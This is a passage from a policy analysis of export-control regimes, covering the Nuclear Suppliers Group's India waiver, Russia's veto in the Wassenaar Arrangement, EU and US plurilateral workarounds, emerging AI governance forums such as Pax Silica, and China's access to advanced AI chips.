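
### A responsible supplier or a favoured friend?

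Srivastava called India's commitments a net gain for non-proliferation, whatever one thought of the nuclear deal. He argued that pressing India to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty would fail, since India would not disarm and the treaty could not admit it as a nuclear power. A waiver, in his view, at least brought more reactors under inspection and a capable supplier under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. Kimball called the waiver "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" because it gave India benefits that other countries had earned by renouncing nuclear weapons.

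The exception probably did little to increase India's export restraint. India had its main export-control laws in place by 2005, and its export record was already much better than Pakistan's or China's. Hope of better relations with the United States may have encouraged some of those laws, much as hope of membership may have encouraged China's. The clearest direct gain was inspection of civilian reactors, but India chose which reactors to include.

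The visible damage from India's waiver was also smaller than critics feared. The group has not extended the waiver to Pakistan, and countries without nuclear weapons have not left the treaty in protest. The damage to the authority of the 1992 rule is harder to measure. Several governments accepted the waiver under pressure from the United States, which had pushed for the rule.

Friendship was only part of the reason India and Pakistan were treated differently, because their export records also differed greatly. But the members never tested whether a country with India's record and no powerful sponsor would have received the same treatment, which written criteria would have let them do. The six objectors' conditions would have required more of India than it had already offered and given members a standard to apply to Pakistan. India might have refused them, and its civilian reactors might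 then have stayed outside inspection. The group avoided that risk, and since 2016 its members have been arguing over the general criteria they did not write in 2008.

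## Making decisions with a hostile member inside

The consensus rule that let China keep India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group has also let Russia hold up decisions in the Wassenaar Arrangement since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*, most other Wassenaar members regard the invasion as a breach of the arrangement's principles. They cannot remove Russia, so they have looked for ways to tighten controls without its consent.

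### What a veto can and cannot stop

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) require consensus to change the control list or admit new members, but not to license exports. A government may also control goods not on the list.

A veto can keep an item off the common list, but other members can still restrict that item under their own laws. Russia cannot remove an item by itself either, because removals also need consensus. A hostile member can at most freeze the list, which becomes less useful as technology advances.

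To join the Wassenaar Arrangement, a state must make arms or industrial equipment, follow non-proliferation policies and run effective export controls. But the regime has no procedure for removing a member that stops meeting these conditions. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, explains that expulsion would need the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia. Russia has reasons to stay, because its seat gives it status, a veto over proposals that would harm it, and some assurance that the others will not turn the regime against it.

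Other members might oppose expulsion too. William Reinsch, who ran US export controls under President Clinton, warned in CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* that trying to create a "Wassenaar minus one" could produce a group missing three or four members.

### What Russia has blocked

The members meet in private, and their public statements are uninformative. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) records only that work on the lists "progressed". Most of the evidence about vetoes comes from governments opposed to Russia and from researchers, but their accounts agree.

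SIPRI reports that the members discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), but since 2022 have failed to adopt several major proposals. In its *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 8 September 2025, the European Commission blames Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes the regimes agreed in 2024. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), which summarises a European Parliament research briefing, describes the EU's later additions, including quantum technology, chipmaking and testing equipment, and advanced computing chips, as technologies that Russia had blocked.

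Russia contributes to the delay, but the regime would have been slow to respond to new kinds of chip even without it. Its members hold one plenary meeting a year, and CSIS estimates that adding a new technology takes up to three years.

Russia has also kept out new members. Montenegro, which belongs to NATO, began trying to join about ten years ago and says it meets all the conditions. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), a reprinted Radio Free Europe report, quotes a Montenegrin government document that accuses Russia of obstructing the admission of new members "for some time". The Russian embassy did not answer Radio Free Europe's questions. The European Commission has said that one member, which it did not name, is also blocking Albania. Keeping Montenegro out probably causes little leakage, since its laws already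 refer to the Wassenaar lists, but it denies the country a vote on the rules it applies.

The missile and nuclear regimes, which also include Russia, have had trouble reaching agreement. Brockmann and Héau find in *The multilateral export control regimes* that in 2023, for the second year running, neither group could agree on a public statement after its annual meeting. The missile regime's members apparently could not agree on their next chair either. Both groups continued their technical work, and the nuclear suppliers made several small changes to their lists.

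### From blocked proposal to national law

Experts from the member governments work out a definition of the item, including the technical thresholds above which it needs a licence. When Russia then withholds its consent, willing governments usually work around it by putting the item on their national lists. Because they share a definition, they don't have to write separate ones, whose differences exporters could exploit. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* finds that a growing number of states, and the EU, have adopted controls that members had discussed inside the regime.

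In the best-known case, the United States acted on its own in October 2022, restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It then negotiated directly with the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the most advanced equipment, and both introduced similar controls in 2023. Reinsch observes that this was possible because there were few other producers and all were allies.

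| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | The Netherlands cooperates with the United States on controls for chipmaking equipment; Japan also agrees to match US controls |
| July and September 2023 | The Japanese and then the Dutch controls take effect |
| February–August 2024 | France, Britain, Canada, Italy and others add quantum technology, chip technology or both to their national lists |
| 6 September 2024 | The United States eases exports to countries with matching controls |
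| 23 May 2025 | All 27 EU governments report that they have accepted extra commitments |
| 8 September 2025 | The European Commission puts the extra items on the EU list |
| 15 November 2025 | The EU controls take effect |
| 20 November 2026 | A second round of EU additions takes effect |

#### The American incentive

The US rule of September 2024 added controls on quantum computing, chipmaking and additive manufacturing, and created a licence exception for partners. American firms can export an item without applying for a licence each time if the destination country has equivalent controls on that item, so a country may qualify for one item and not another. CSIS counted 24 technologies covered by the exception and eleven eligible countries (Japan, Australia and nine in Europe).

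The United States made neutral countries a similar offer in the 1980s. Under the 2024 rule, governments need not sign a treaty or agree on every item. The exception also gives each of them a direct benefit to weigh against the sales its exporters lose. But it works only if American officials know which countries make the technology. If they overlook an important producer, the technology may keep leaking even though every listed partner complies.

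#### The European legal route

The European Commission had a harder legal problem. It could not write its own uniform controls, except for surveillance technology, because the member states, not the Commission, belong to Wassenaar. Under Article 17 of the EU's dual-use regulation, the Commission can update the common list only to match commitments that member states have accepted in the regimes or by treaty.

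In May 2024 EU foreign ministers asked for further work on a legal way to adopt controls that Russia had blocked in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* describes their proposal for an act that would let the EU add items temporarily. The Commission instead used the existing article. On 23 May 2025 the member states told it that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", and the Commission treated this as sufficient although the regime had not adopted the items.

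The regulation went through even though a strict reader could argue that a promise among 27 governments is not a commitment within a regime of 42. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU had two months to object, and the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* confirms that the Commission published the regulation after this period. *EU updates Dual-Use Control List*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a new "500 series" of entries that separates these items from those the regimes had agreed.

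The EU has since repeated the procedure. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters, lists further additions to the 500 series, including equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium on chips, making masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography and cleaning single wafers. The procedure still requires consensus, because all 27 governments must accept the extra commitments, but the group is smaller and excludes Russia.

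The power the European Commission used was also limited to five years from September 2021. In July, the Commission asked for another five in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

### What the whole group can still agree

Russia has not blocked every decision. At their meeting in Vienna on 3–4 December 2025, the members updated control-list entries covering lasers, imaging sensors, seabed-surveying equipment and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. They revised their compliance advice for exporters and continued to exchange information on arms transfers during the year. They reviewed pending membership applications but announced no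 new members.

These are modest results, but they keep the list in use. György Molnár, head of the regime's secretariat, told a conference in August 2026 that the secretariat holds regular discussions with 45 non-member countries. In *General Debate Statement* (2026), he calls the lists "a public good" open to any country. CSIS names Taiwan, Singapore and Israel among the non-members with similar controls. Some of China's controlled items, including drones, also come from the Wassenaar list, according to a Chinese government statement cited in a February 2026 South China Morning Post report.

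The members were due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026 and mark the regime's 30th anniversary. No outcome was public by 5 December.

### Keeping the regime and adding controls outside it

Most governments willing to adopt new controls have so far stayed in the regimes and used plurilateral controls, which are matching controls that some members adopt when the whole regime cannot agree. This preserves the common list and the meetings where experts compare definitions. SIPRI argues that governments still value the regimes, because the regimes have survived and proposals to replace them lack support. CSIS reports that some experts already regard the network of matching controls as a regime in practice.

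The main objection is that national lists do not match well. More than half of EU member states have controls beyond the common list. The Commission has warned of "forum shopping", in which a company moves a product to a member state that does not control it and exports it from there. EU law offers a partial remedy, since the Commission publishes the national lists together and a government can require a licence for an item on another government's list (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026). Governments outside the EU have no equivalent arrangement, and small companies struggle to follow the different rules.

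Partners also lose some protection against the strongest government among them. In October 2023, without Dutch agreement, the United States extended its chip controls to two older types of lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The European Commission concluded that individual countries were exposed to pressure because Europe had no common voice. A formal regime would not necessarily have prevented this, since the United States also acted alone in the 1982 pipeline dispute, when such a regime existed.

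Matching controls do not prevent diversion either. Despite the allies' separate controls on Russia, Western parts still reach its weapons through intermediaries in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. After one overnight attack in October 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine said Russia had used 549 weapon systems containing nearly 103,000 foreign-made components. Zelensky has an interest in drawing attention to this trade, but the European Parliament briefing cites customs data and examinations of Russian equipment that support the general finding.

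The regime could also stop producing useful drafts for governments to adopt. SIPRI notes reports that in March 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings. If American experts stay away, the other members may struggle to define controls on technologies that American companies know best.

### Starting a new group without Russia

Supporters of a new group argue that Russia will block the subjects that matter most. Wolf and Weinstein point out that Russia belongs to three of the four consensus regimes. They add that after the 2022 invasion, the allies took months to build information-sharing arrangements and personal contacts that would normally have taken years, and that a new regime could use them.

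The proposals differ in scope. Reinsch favours small regimes, each covering one technology and including only the few countries that make it, because they would agree more easily. A former National Security Council official made a similar case in Export Compliance Daily's *Wassenaar Can't Adapt to Modern Export Control Concerns, Former NSC Official Says* (2022). Benson and Mouradian's *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* proposes a much broader economic security body that would also coordinate investment screening, supply chains and industrial policy.

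A single-technology group fits chipmaking equipment well, because a few allied countries make the most advanced machines. It would fit less well where there are many producers or a leading producer is a rival. In the broader version, governments that agree on the military uses of a machine may disagree about subsidies or trade, and under a consensus rule these disputes could hold up the controls.

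Another objection is that India and Turkey, which belong to Wassenaar, might not join a Western successor. European governments also worry that a successor would openly target China and damage their trade. China's foreign ministry already accuses "certain countries" of trying to turn the existing regimes into "a new COCOM". Wassenaar's members can answer that its rules name no target and that Russia and India helped to approve them. A list written only by American allies would lack this defence, and non-members that now copy Wassenaar's list might stop.

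Closing Wassenaar would also cause legal problems, because many countries' export laws rely on its lists. Members could avoid this by keeping the old regime alongside the new one, but they would then need staff for both. Brockmann and Héau found that in 2023 researchers and former officials were widely discussing proposals for a new regime, but members said little about them in public. The legal problems and the need for extra staff may explain why.

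In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a narrower group concerned with supply chains for AI and semiconductors. Ten more countries signed its declaration in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The group has not replaced Wassenaar.

### Changing the decision rule

Members could instead keep Wassenaar and allow a large majority to add items to the list. This would remove the need for the EU's legal workaround and give every willing member the same text on the same day. It would go further than the National Academies panel's 1987 proposal for COCOM, which relaxed the unanimity rule only for removing items.

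Ending the members' vetoes would itself require consensus, and Russia has no reason to give up its own. Other members may also want to keep theirs, including governments that have no sympathy for Russia but fear that a majority would restrict their exports. Some might leave if they lost the veto, which could weaken the regime more than the veto does.

Majority voting would also achieve less than it appears to, because the lists are only politically binding, as Brockmann and Héau stress. Russia could lose a vote on quantum computers and then refuse to control them. The other members would have a common list, but Russia would remain an uncontrolled supplier. For existing members, the gain over plurilateral controls would therefore be mostly legal convenience and a single reference for non-members.

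Keeping the regime and adding plurilateral controls currently has the strongest case of the three options. Governments can do it without Russia's permission, and it preserves the common list that non-members copy. It is also the easiest to reverse, since members could move their extra controls onto the common list if Russia's position changed.

### Why admission is hard to undo

Admitting Russia was easy to justify in 1996, when the other members wanted its cooperation on arms sales, but nobody could be sure how it would behave 26 years later. The consensus rule made the decision close to permanent, because members can reverse an admission only if the newcomer agrees, whereas they can reconsider a refusal at any time.

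Refusing a rival has drawbacks too, as the missile regime's long dispute with China showed, so a regime should not always do it. But when founders doubt a candidate's conduct, they should settle the terms of removal before admitting it. They could require members to renew their seats periodically, let the others suspend a member that breaks specified promises, or bar a member from voting on its own case. A candidate may accept such terms to get in, but once it has a veto it can block them.

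Founders can also limit what a veto blocks. Wassenaar's members could act despite Russia's objections because the regime left licensing to each government. If new national controls had needed joint approval, Russia could have stopped the Dutch, Japanese and American measures as well.

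## Which AI forums leave out which developers

Frontier AI has no equivalent of COCOM or the Wassenaar Arrangement. Governments discuss it in a growing number of forums, but none has adopted a control list or a common rule for licensing exports. They use some forums to share knowledge about the risks of advanced models and others to agree on rules or common policies. One US-led group also aims to keep sensitive technology away from rivals.

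The United States and China are the two countries whose presence matters most. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, estimated that the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had roughly 15 per cent (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Brookings Institution briefing).

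| Forum | Members | Main purpose | Binding force | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit (November 2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Sharing safety knowledge | Political declaration | Yes | Yes |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2024) | Founded by nine countries and the EU | Sharing safety knowledge | Voluntary cooperation | Yes | No |
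| US–China AI Dialogue (2026) | Two countries | Sharing safety knowledge | Leaders' agreement to talk | Yes | Yes |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process (2023) | G7 countries and the EU | Setting rules | Voluntary code for companies | Yes | No |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (July 2026) | All 193 UN members | Setting rules | Discussion only | Yes, at working level | Yes |
| AI Opportunity statement (June 2026) | 35 signatories | Setting rules, with a preference for light regulation | Joint statement | Yes | No |
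| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | 29 signatories | Setting rules and spreading technology | Founding agreement | No | Yes |
| Pax Silica (December 2025) | 24 signatories after June 2026 | Securing supply chains | Non-binding declaration | Yes | No |
| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | 10 signatories | Denying technology | Political commitment | Yes | No |

The United States takes part in eight of the nine forums and China in four. Only three include both countries, and none of those three can require a company to do anything.

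### Sharing safety knowledge

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China, despite objections from politicians in the governing party, including former prime minister Liz Truss. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that a serious AI strategy had to try to engage all the leading AI powers. The United States and China both signed the closing declaration, in which signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies to work on testing new models before release.

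Most practical work between governments has continued without China. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government bodies that test models. Its founders were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They compare testing methods, for example by evaluating the same model separately and checking whether the results agree.

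The American member of the network, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. These companies make most of the leading American models. Members of the network can download and test a Chinese open-weight model only after its developer has published it.

China has proposed work that overlaps with the network's. In July 2026, at a UN technology summit in Geneva, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. Two groups of testers may therefore develop separate methods for the same problem.

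Membership of the wider summits has not stabilized either. China signed the closing statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused.

### Setting rules

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when it chaired the G7. That October the G7 governments published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, and companies can now report publicly on how they follow it. The G7 updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the Hiroshima Process in the texts that G7 leaders adopted in Évian, France, in June.

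At Évian the leaders dealt with AI companies more directly. They had lunch with executives from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Salesforce and the French company Mistral, and discussed AI infrastructure, supply chains and sharing information about incidents. France also invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea, but not China, to join discussions at the summit.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the widest membership. Tanner and colleagues describe its first session, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members. Companies, academics and civil society groups also took part. In the consultations beforehand, governments' top priority was building their own capacity to use AI, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House science adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke mainly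 about adoption and economic growth. The EU warned against a race to the bottom in standards.

The UN forum is the most legitimate because every state has a seat. But it has not yet placed any concrete obligation on states, and its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Some participants in a Brookings discussion thought the Geneva talks had stayed abstract. The UN panel's leaders also declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise its evidence.

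Outside the UN, each of the two powers has gathered its own supporters. At a summit in Washington on 25–26 June 2026, the United States and 34 partners signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. It belongs with the rule-setting forums because the signatories agreed on an approach to regulation, even though they favor less of it.

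China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders later that year. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the organization, with its provisional headquarters in that city. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships at the conference with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South. These are probably the other 28 signatories.

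Chinese officials describe the organisation as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. Xi has also used it to promote Chinese open-weight models, which poorer countries can run without depending on an American company. Unlike in the older export-control regimes, China can shape this organisation's rules from the start. A founding agreement is a firmer step than a joint statement, but it mainly creates an institution and does not by itself settle what, if anything, members will have to do.

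### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The State Department's Pax Silica initiative aims to make the supply of chips, critical minerals, energy and other inputs for AI more secure. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, lists seven founding signatories: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Ten more joined in June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the initiative as a way to strengthen supply chains among trusted partners.

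Counts of Pax Silica's membership vary. Tanner and colleagues give 24 signatories after the June summit, including the EU, while ITIF gives 25 by August. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The counts probably differ partly because the sources treat the EU and Taiwan, which endorsed the principles in a separate statement, differently.

Bean, a fellow at the research organisation ORF America, calls Pax Silica's design a hub-and-spoke model, in which a common declaration sits alongside agreements between the United States and individual partners. This avoids the consensus rule that has troubled Wassenaar, since the United States can go ahead with one partner when another objects, but it makes the group depend heavily on American priorities. Critics have called Pax Silica unfocused and centred on the United States, and have questioned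 why it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers it the best available group for the purpose, but found few concrete results when he reviewed it after the June summit.

Making one's own supplies more secure does not necessarily deny anything to a rival. The San Francisco Declaration, which ten governments signed on 15 November 2026, moved part of the group closer to denial. The seven founders signed it, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) quotes the State Department's summary at length. The signatories agreed to protect two kinds of asset:

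- **Sensitive technologies** include the goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that AI supply chains need. The declaration covers those that could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, if they stole or acquired them.
- **Critical infrastructure** includes ports, transport and communications networks, energy systems and the digital platforms that manage them.

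The governments also called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect these assets. They proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that the aim is to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

A common framework for identifying sensitive technologies could be the beginning of a control list, but its categories are far broader than a Wassenaar entry with a numerical threshold, so two signatories could both honour the declaration and still license different goods. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration leaves implementation open. The signatories have agreed to cooperate on protecting technology, but the system for doing so is still only a proposal.

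Several important suppliers are missing from the ten. The Netherlands signed the Pax Silica declaration in June but not this one, although its cooperation was essential to the allied controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, did not sign either. The State Department called the meeting a "Founders Retreat" and may have limited the invitations, so their absence doesn't prove that they refused.

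The declaration does not name China, just as the missile regime and Wassenaar do not name their targets. But its references to economic coercion, non-market practices and illicit transfers match familiar American complaints about China, and the Financial Times described the declaration as an effort to protect AI supply chains from China.

#### Funding and the Panama project

Some programmes attached to Pax Silica are less settled than the announcements suggest. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance to a Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times could not establish from public records how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

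In August the department invited bids for a system to check cargo, beginning in Panama, with up to $50 million available. The system would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to estimate which ones carry a higher risk, and speed up customs processing for qualifying shipments. Bean suggests that real-time tracking could help governments enforce export controls on AI chips, so the system could eventually affect diversion. Bureaucracy Times had not confirmed a winning bidder by 17 November. The department would need agreements with other countries before the system could follow a chip beyond Panama.

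### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the signatories of the AI Opportunity statement. According to a summary in China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026), the letter warned that the United States would exclude countries from its AI coalition if they also joined China's organisation. The draft is evidence of what American officials were considering that month, but not that partners have accepted this condition.

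Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both camps, signing the Pax Silica declaration in June and the Chinese organisation's founding agreement in July. It took a similar position in 2021, when it sponsored China's UN resolution criticising export restrictions while belonging to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The United States would hurt itself by carrying out its threat against Kazakhstan, because the country is a potential source of the critical minerals that Pax Silica was set up to secure. Kazakhstan may also have little reason to give up Chinese cooperation for a coalition that has delivered few projects. Bean similarly argues that the American approach will fail if partners do not get clear benefits. The threat would be stronger against a country that relies on American chips or investment.

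China's foreign ministry objects to groups of this kind. After the San Francisco Declaration, it repeated that AI is a common asset of humanity and that governments should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive blocs. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, adds that building supply chains around American allies would raise costs and take markets away from companies in other countries. It also says that a few states should not decide who may take part in AI governance.

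China's objection resembles India's old complaint about suppliers' cartels, and it may appeal to governments outside Pax Silica. But China also has a commercial interest in continuing to buy foreign technology and sell its own. The exclusivity condition in the American draft gave China a better argument than Pax Silica's membership alone did, because the United States was proposing to restrict what its partners could join.

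The same commentary cites a September CSIS report, which found that many middle powers were "joining everything" instead of choosing sides. Only Kazakhstan was known to be in both rival groups in August, so the finding probably describes countries that also attend UN meetings and the global summits more than countries that have joined both Washington's and Beijing's groups.

### Direct steps between the United States and China

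The two governments have also begun to deal with each other directly. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. They took this further during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

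Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the September results. The two sides agreed to establish an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments announced the channel, but the Chinese text describes it in a single sentence that does not define an incident, name the offices that would use the channel or set an opening date.

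The name of the dialogue also differs between the American and Chinese texts. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text keeps "AI" throughout. The difference is small, but China and the United States have disagreed before about what their agreements mean, and separate texts make this easier.

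CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

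Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. His remarks, reported by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), can be read two ways. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which would cover a single drone choosing a target. He then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which might cover only the decision to start a large operation.

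The two readings differ widely, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Trump and Xi also left it out of the joint declaration they issued that day with Vladimir Putin. The declaration's four points, reproduced in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), deal with UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risks. The understanding does build on a November 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

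China's missile promises of the 1990s held best where the wording was precise, which is a reason for caution about promises on military AI. An equally precise text would have to specify which decisions need a human and what that person must be able to do, such as stop an attack. It would still be harder to check than a promise about missiles, because a weapon may look the same from outside whether a person or a program chose its target.

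The Shenzhen meeting also came four days after the San Francisco Declaration and three days after the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. Bessent saw no conflict and said the understanding on human involvement had nothing to do with competition. American officials thus target China on technology while working with it on accidents and war. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

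## What escapes an AI forum that leaves out a leading developer

China is outside Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration, the two American-led groups that come closest to denying technology to other countries. How much its absence matters depends on which technology the members try to withhold. China makes few advanced AI chips and cannot yet make the machines that produce the best ones. But its developers give away models that are only months behind the strongest ones American companies sell.

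The table gives a rough estimate of outside replacement, r in the earlier denial formula, for each layer of the technology.

| What the members withhold | Outside replacement (r) | Other ways around the control | How long denial lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most advanced chipmaking machines | Close to zero | Getting more out of older machines | Until after 2030 |
| Advanced AI chips | Low, perhaps 0.1 to 0.4 | Smuggling; renting chips abroad | About three to four years |
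| The strongest models on sale | High after a delay | Distillation | Some months |
| Any ability an open-weight model already has | Complete | None needed | No time at all |

### China's own chips

The UN panel puts the US share of AI supercomputing power already running at about 75 per cent and China's at about 15 per cent. The gap in chip production is much wider. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's newest chip also has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output would equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power.

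Other estimates are similar or lower. CFR (the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute) assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026, more than Epoch AI expects, and still put its output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei's output will be only 1–2 per cent of that of the whole United States. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, another American supplier, shipped two million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

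Shortages of advanced lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory hold Huawei back. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon. US controls restrict the sale of advanced ones to China, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made ones until after 2030. Without them, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor, is more pressing in 2026.

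Huawei has covered part of the memory shortage with foreign goods. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Pakistan's Khan network also depended on parts from member countries to act as an outside supplier. Tighter policing of memory sales would therefore lower r as well as d.

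### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has probably given China a large part of its AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the smuggled total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the AI computing power China had.

That range is wide because so little can be observed directly. Customs records provide one check: China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling. Two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six.

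At the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Higher prices also reduce the computing power a buyer can get for the same budget, a form of denial that the formula leaves out. The Chinese government's own limits on imports probably caused some of the increase.

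### The H200 licences

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to House committee figures reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips between December and May, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. At least 272,000 of those were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military.

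Few of the chips arrived, mainly because of Chinese policy. Reuters' sources said about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because the Chinese government had not approved large imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited quantities for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should favour Chinese chips for running them. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October and then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

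The stockpile and the sales figure are hard to reconcile. $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, while Epoch AI puts the price of a newer Nvidia chip at roughly $40,000. Either the stockpile is smaller than the sources said, or Nvidia recorded most of those sales in other quarters or has not yet recorded them.

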